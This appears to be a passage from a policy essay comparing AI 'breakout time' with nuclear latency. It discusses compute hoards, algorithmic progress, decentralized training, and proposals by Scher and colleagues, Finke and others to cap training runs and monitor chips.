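Distance matters less if the chips are already in a few large data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that developers could spread one enormous training run over 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centres with less data passing between them. Training over the ordinary internet on thousands of separate computers is still much less advanced. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training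 over the internet scale?* points out that many plans for monitoring AI depend on this kind of training remaining far behind.

The calculation also assumes that the first attempt succeeds and that every chip is available, but a government would have to take chips from paying customers. Denain and Wu explain that the final run follows a long series of experiments, test runs and unreleased models. If that work took four times as much computing as the final run, the 145 days would become about two years and the 50 days about eight months. A state copying a known method would need fewer experiments. Training also consists of steps that must happen in order, so beyond some point adding chips stops helping, and the nine-day figure may be unattainable.

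Better algorithms shorten the time needed to turn latent capability into actual capability. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year.

| Years of progress | Operations for the same ability | Time on 100,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 145 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 days | 100,000 |
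| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 48 days | 33,000 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 16 days | 11,000 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5 days | 3,700 |

A hoard of chips could therefore become more useful as it ages. If 9% of the chips fail in a year while algorithms become three times as efficient, the remaining chips can do 2.7 times as much as the full hoard could at the start of the year. Algorithms can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

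### How AI latency differs from nuclear latency

On paper, a state with 100,000 connected H100s could complete the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in just under five months. That falls within the three to six months that Levite and Dalton use to define a nuclear threshold state. But a state that crosses the nuclear threshold has a bomb, whereas nobody knows whether the model produced by this run would be dangerous, and governments have not agreed on which abilities would count as dangerous.

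A fixed limit on training also becomes outdated quickly. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ operations. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Outsiders often can't tell precisely how much computing went into training a model. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, a fourfold range.

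AI has no single material to count, because better algorithms or training on another model's outputs can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Most of the chips belong to companies that bought them to make money, which Levite and Dalton would call latency. They would call it hedging if a government built up the same stock as an option for later, but its data centres could look identical to the companies' own.

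Early nuclear programmes are similarly ambiguous, as Levite and Dalton note, but nuclear work eventually reaches steps with few civilian uses, such as enrichment far above 20%. AI work may never reach such a step. A company preparing to break an agreement would buy chips, hire researchers and run experiments, as it would for its next commercial model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users. It could presumably move much of the computing that serves users to training. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could train 23 models on the scale of the original GPT-4 every month.

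Staying latent is also cheaper in AI than in nuclear work, because AI companies earn money from their chips and researchers in the meantime.

### Proposals to count chips and cap training

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. At the rate used above, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one.

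Governments would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones. Sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections would help. Scher and colleagues argue that the search would be necessary even though new chips will soon far outnumber old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Epoch AI finds that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, chips more than two years old would make up about 9% of the total, but 9% of 20 million H100-equivalents is 1.8 million, more than the largest stock in the breakout example.

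The agreement would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms would otherwise keep reducing the number of chips a violator needed. Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They expect verification to be practical because so few people have the skills to do this research, and they suggest using interviews and whistleblower programmes to verify compliance.

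The hardest objection to answer is that breakout time would be short. Under the proposal, large data centres would keep running existing models. If a government expelled the inspectors, a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours and complete the example run in five months. Scher and colleagues accept that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend breakout time to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using current AI, and they rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement to stop a violator. Inspectors can warn other governments but, as Iran's case shows, can't make them agree on a response.

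The cap would not deal with models that are already public. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B each took several times more computing to train than the proposed limit allows. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, would have enough memory to run the trillion-parameter model described earlier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the use of dangerous models would take more invasive measures, which is one reason they want a halt before anyone trains them.

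*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, starts from how much warning governments need. It uses the 2015 Iran deal as a template and proposes limits that would keep everyone at least two to three years away from a dangerous system. This margin is longer than the one year in the Iran deal because AI progress is harder to predict and each new model helps developers build the next. If someone leaked a better algorithm, the authority in charge would lower the limits.

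By the post's own estimates, that target would be hard to meet. Its author believes that the best models are one to two years from being able to develop their successors without human help, and suggests destroying the weights of several of them. But rivals could still start from open models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. At the current pace, those rivals would be roughly 18 to 32 months from having a model with the same ability. To be confident of even two years, governments would also have to restrict chips tightly enough to slow progress.

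An agreement also needs rules for leaving it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken so far. If a country outside the agreement started building such a data centre, members could leave in time to stay ahead. The notice period gives less protection against a member that already has the chips. That member could spend the four months preparing data and software, start training on the day it left, and finish the example run 50 days later on 290,000 H100s. Finke also warns that a fixed expiry date would encourage developers to prepare beforehand if they expected no renewal.

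AI Frontiers rejects nuclear controls as a template for AI. It argues that if open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have little reason to stockpile restricted chips, and a regime that counts chips will miss the uses that matter. It prefers standards and regulators for particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration. This objection is strong for harms that someone could cause with an already public model, but weaker for a danger that appears only in much larger models, because a safety standard for medical software would not stop anyone from training such a model.

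Monitoring on this scale could also help an authoritarian government, since it would centralise data centres and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that risk, arguing that leaving superintelligence to a private company would concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. That argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone else would be accepting definite harm from surveillance in return for a speculative benefit.
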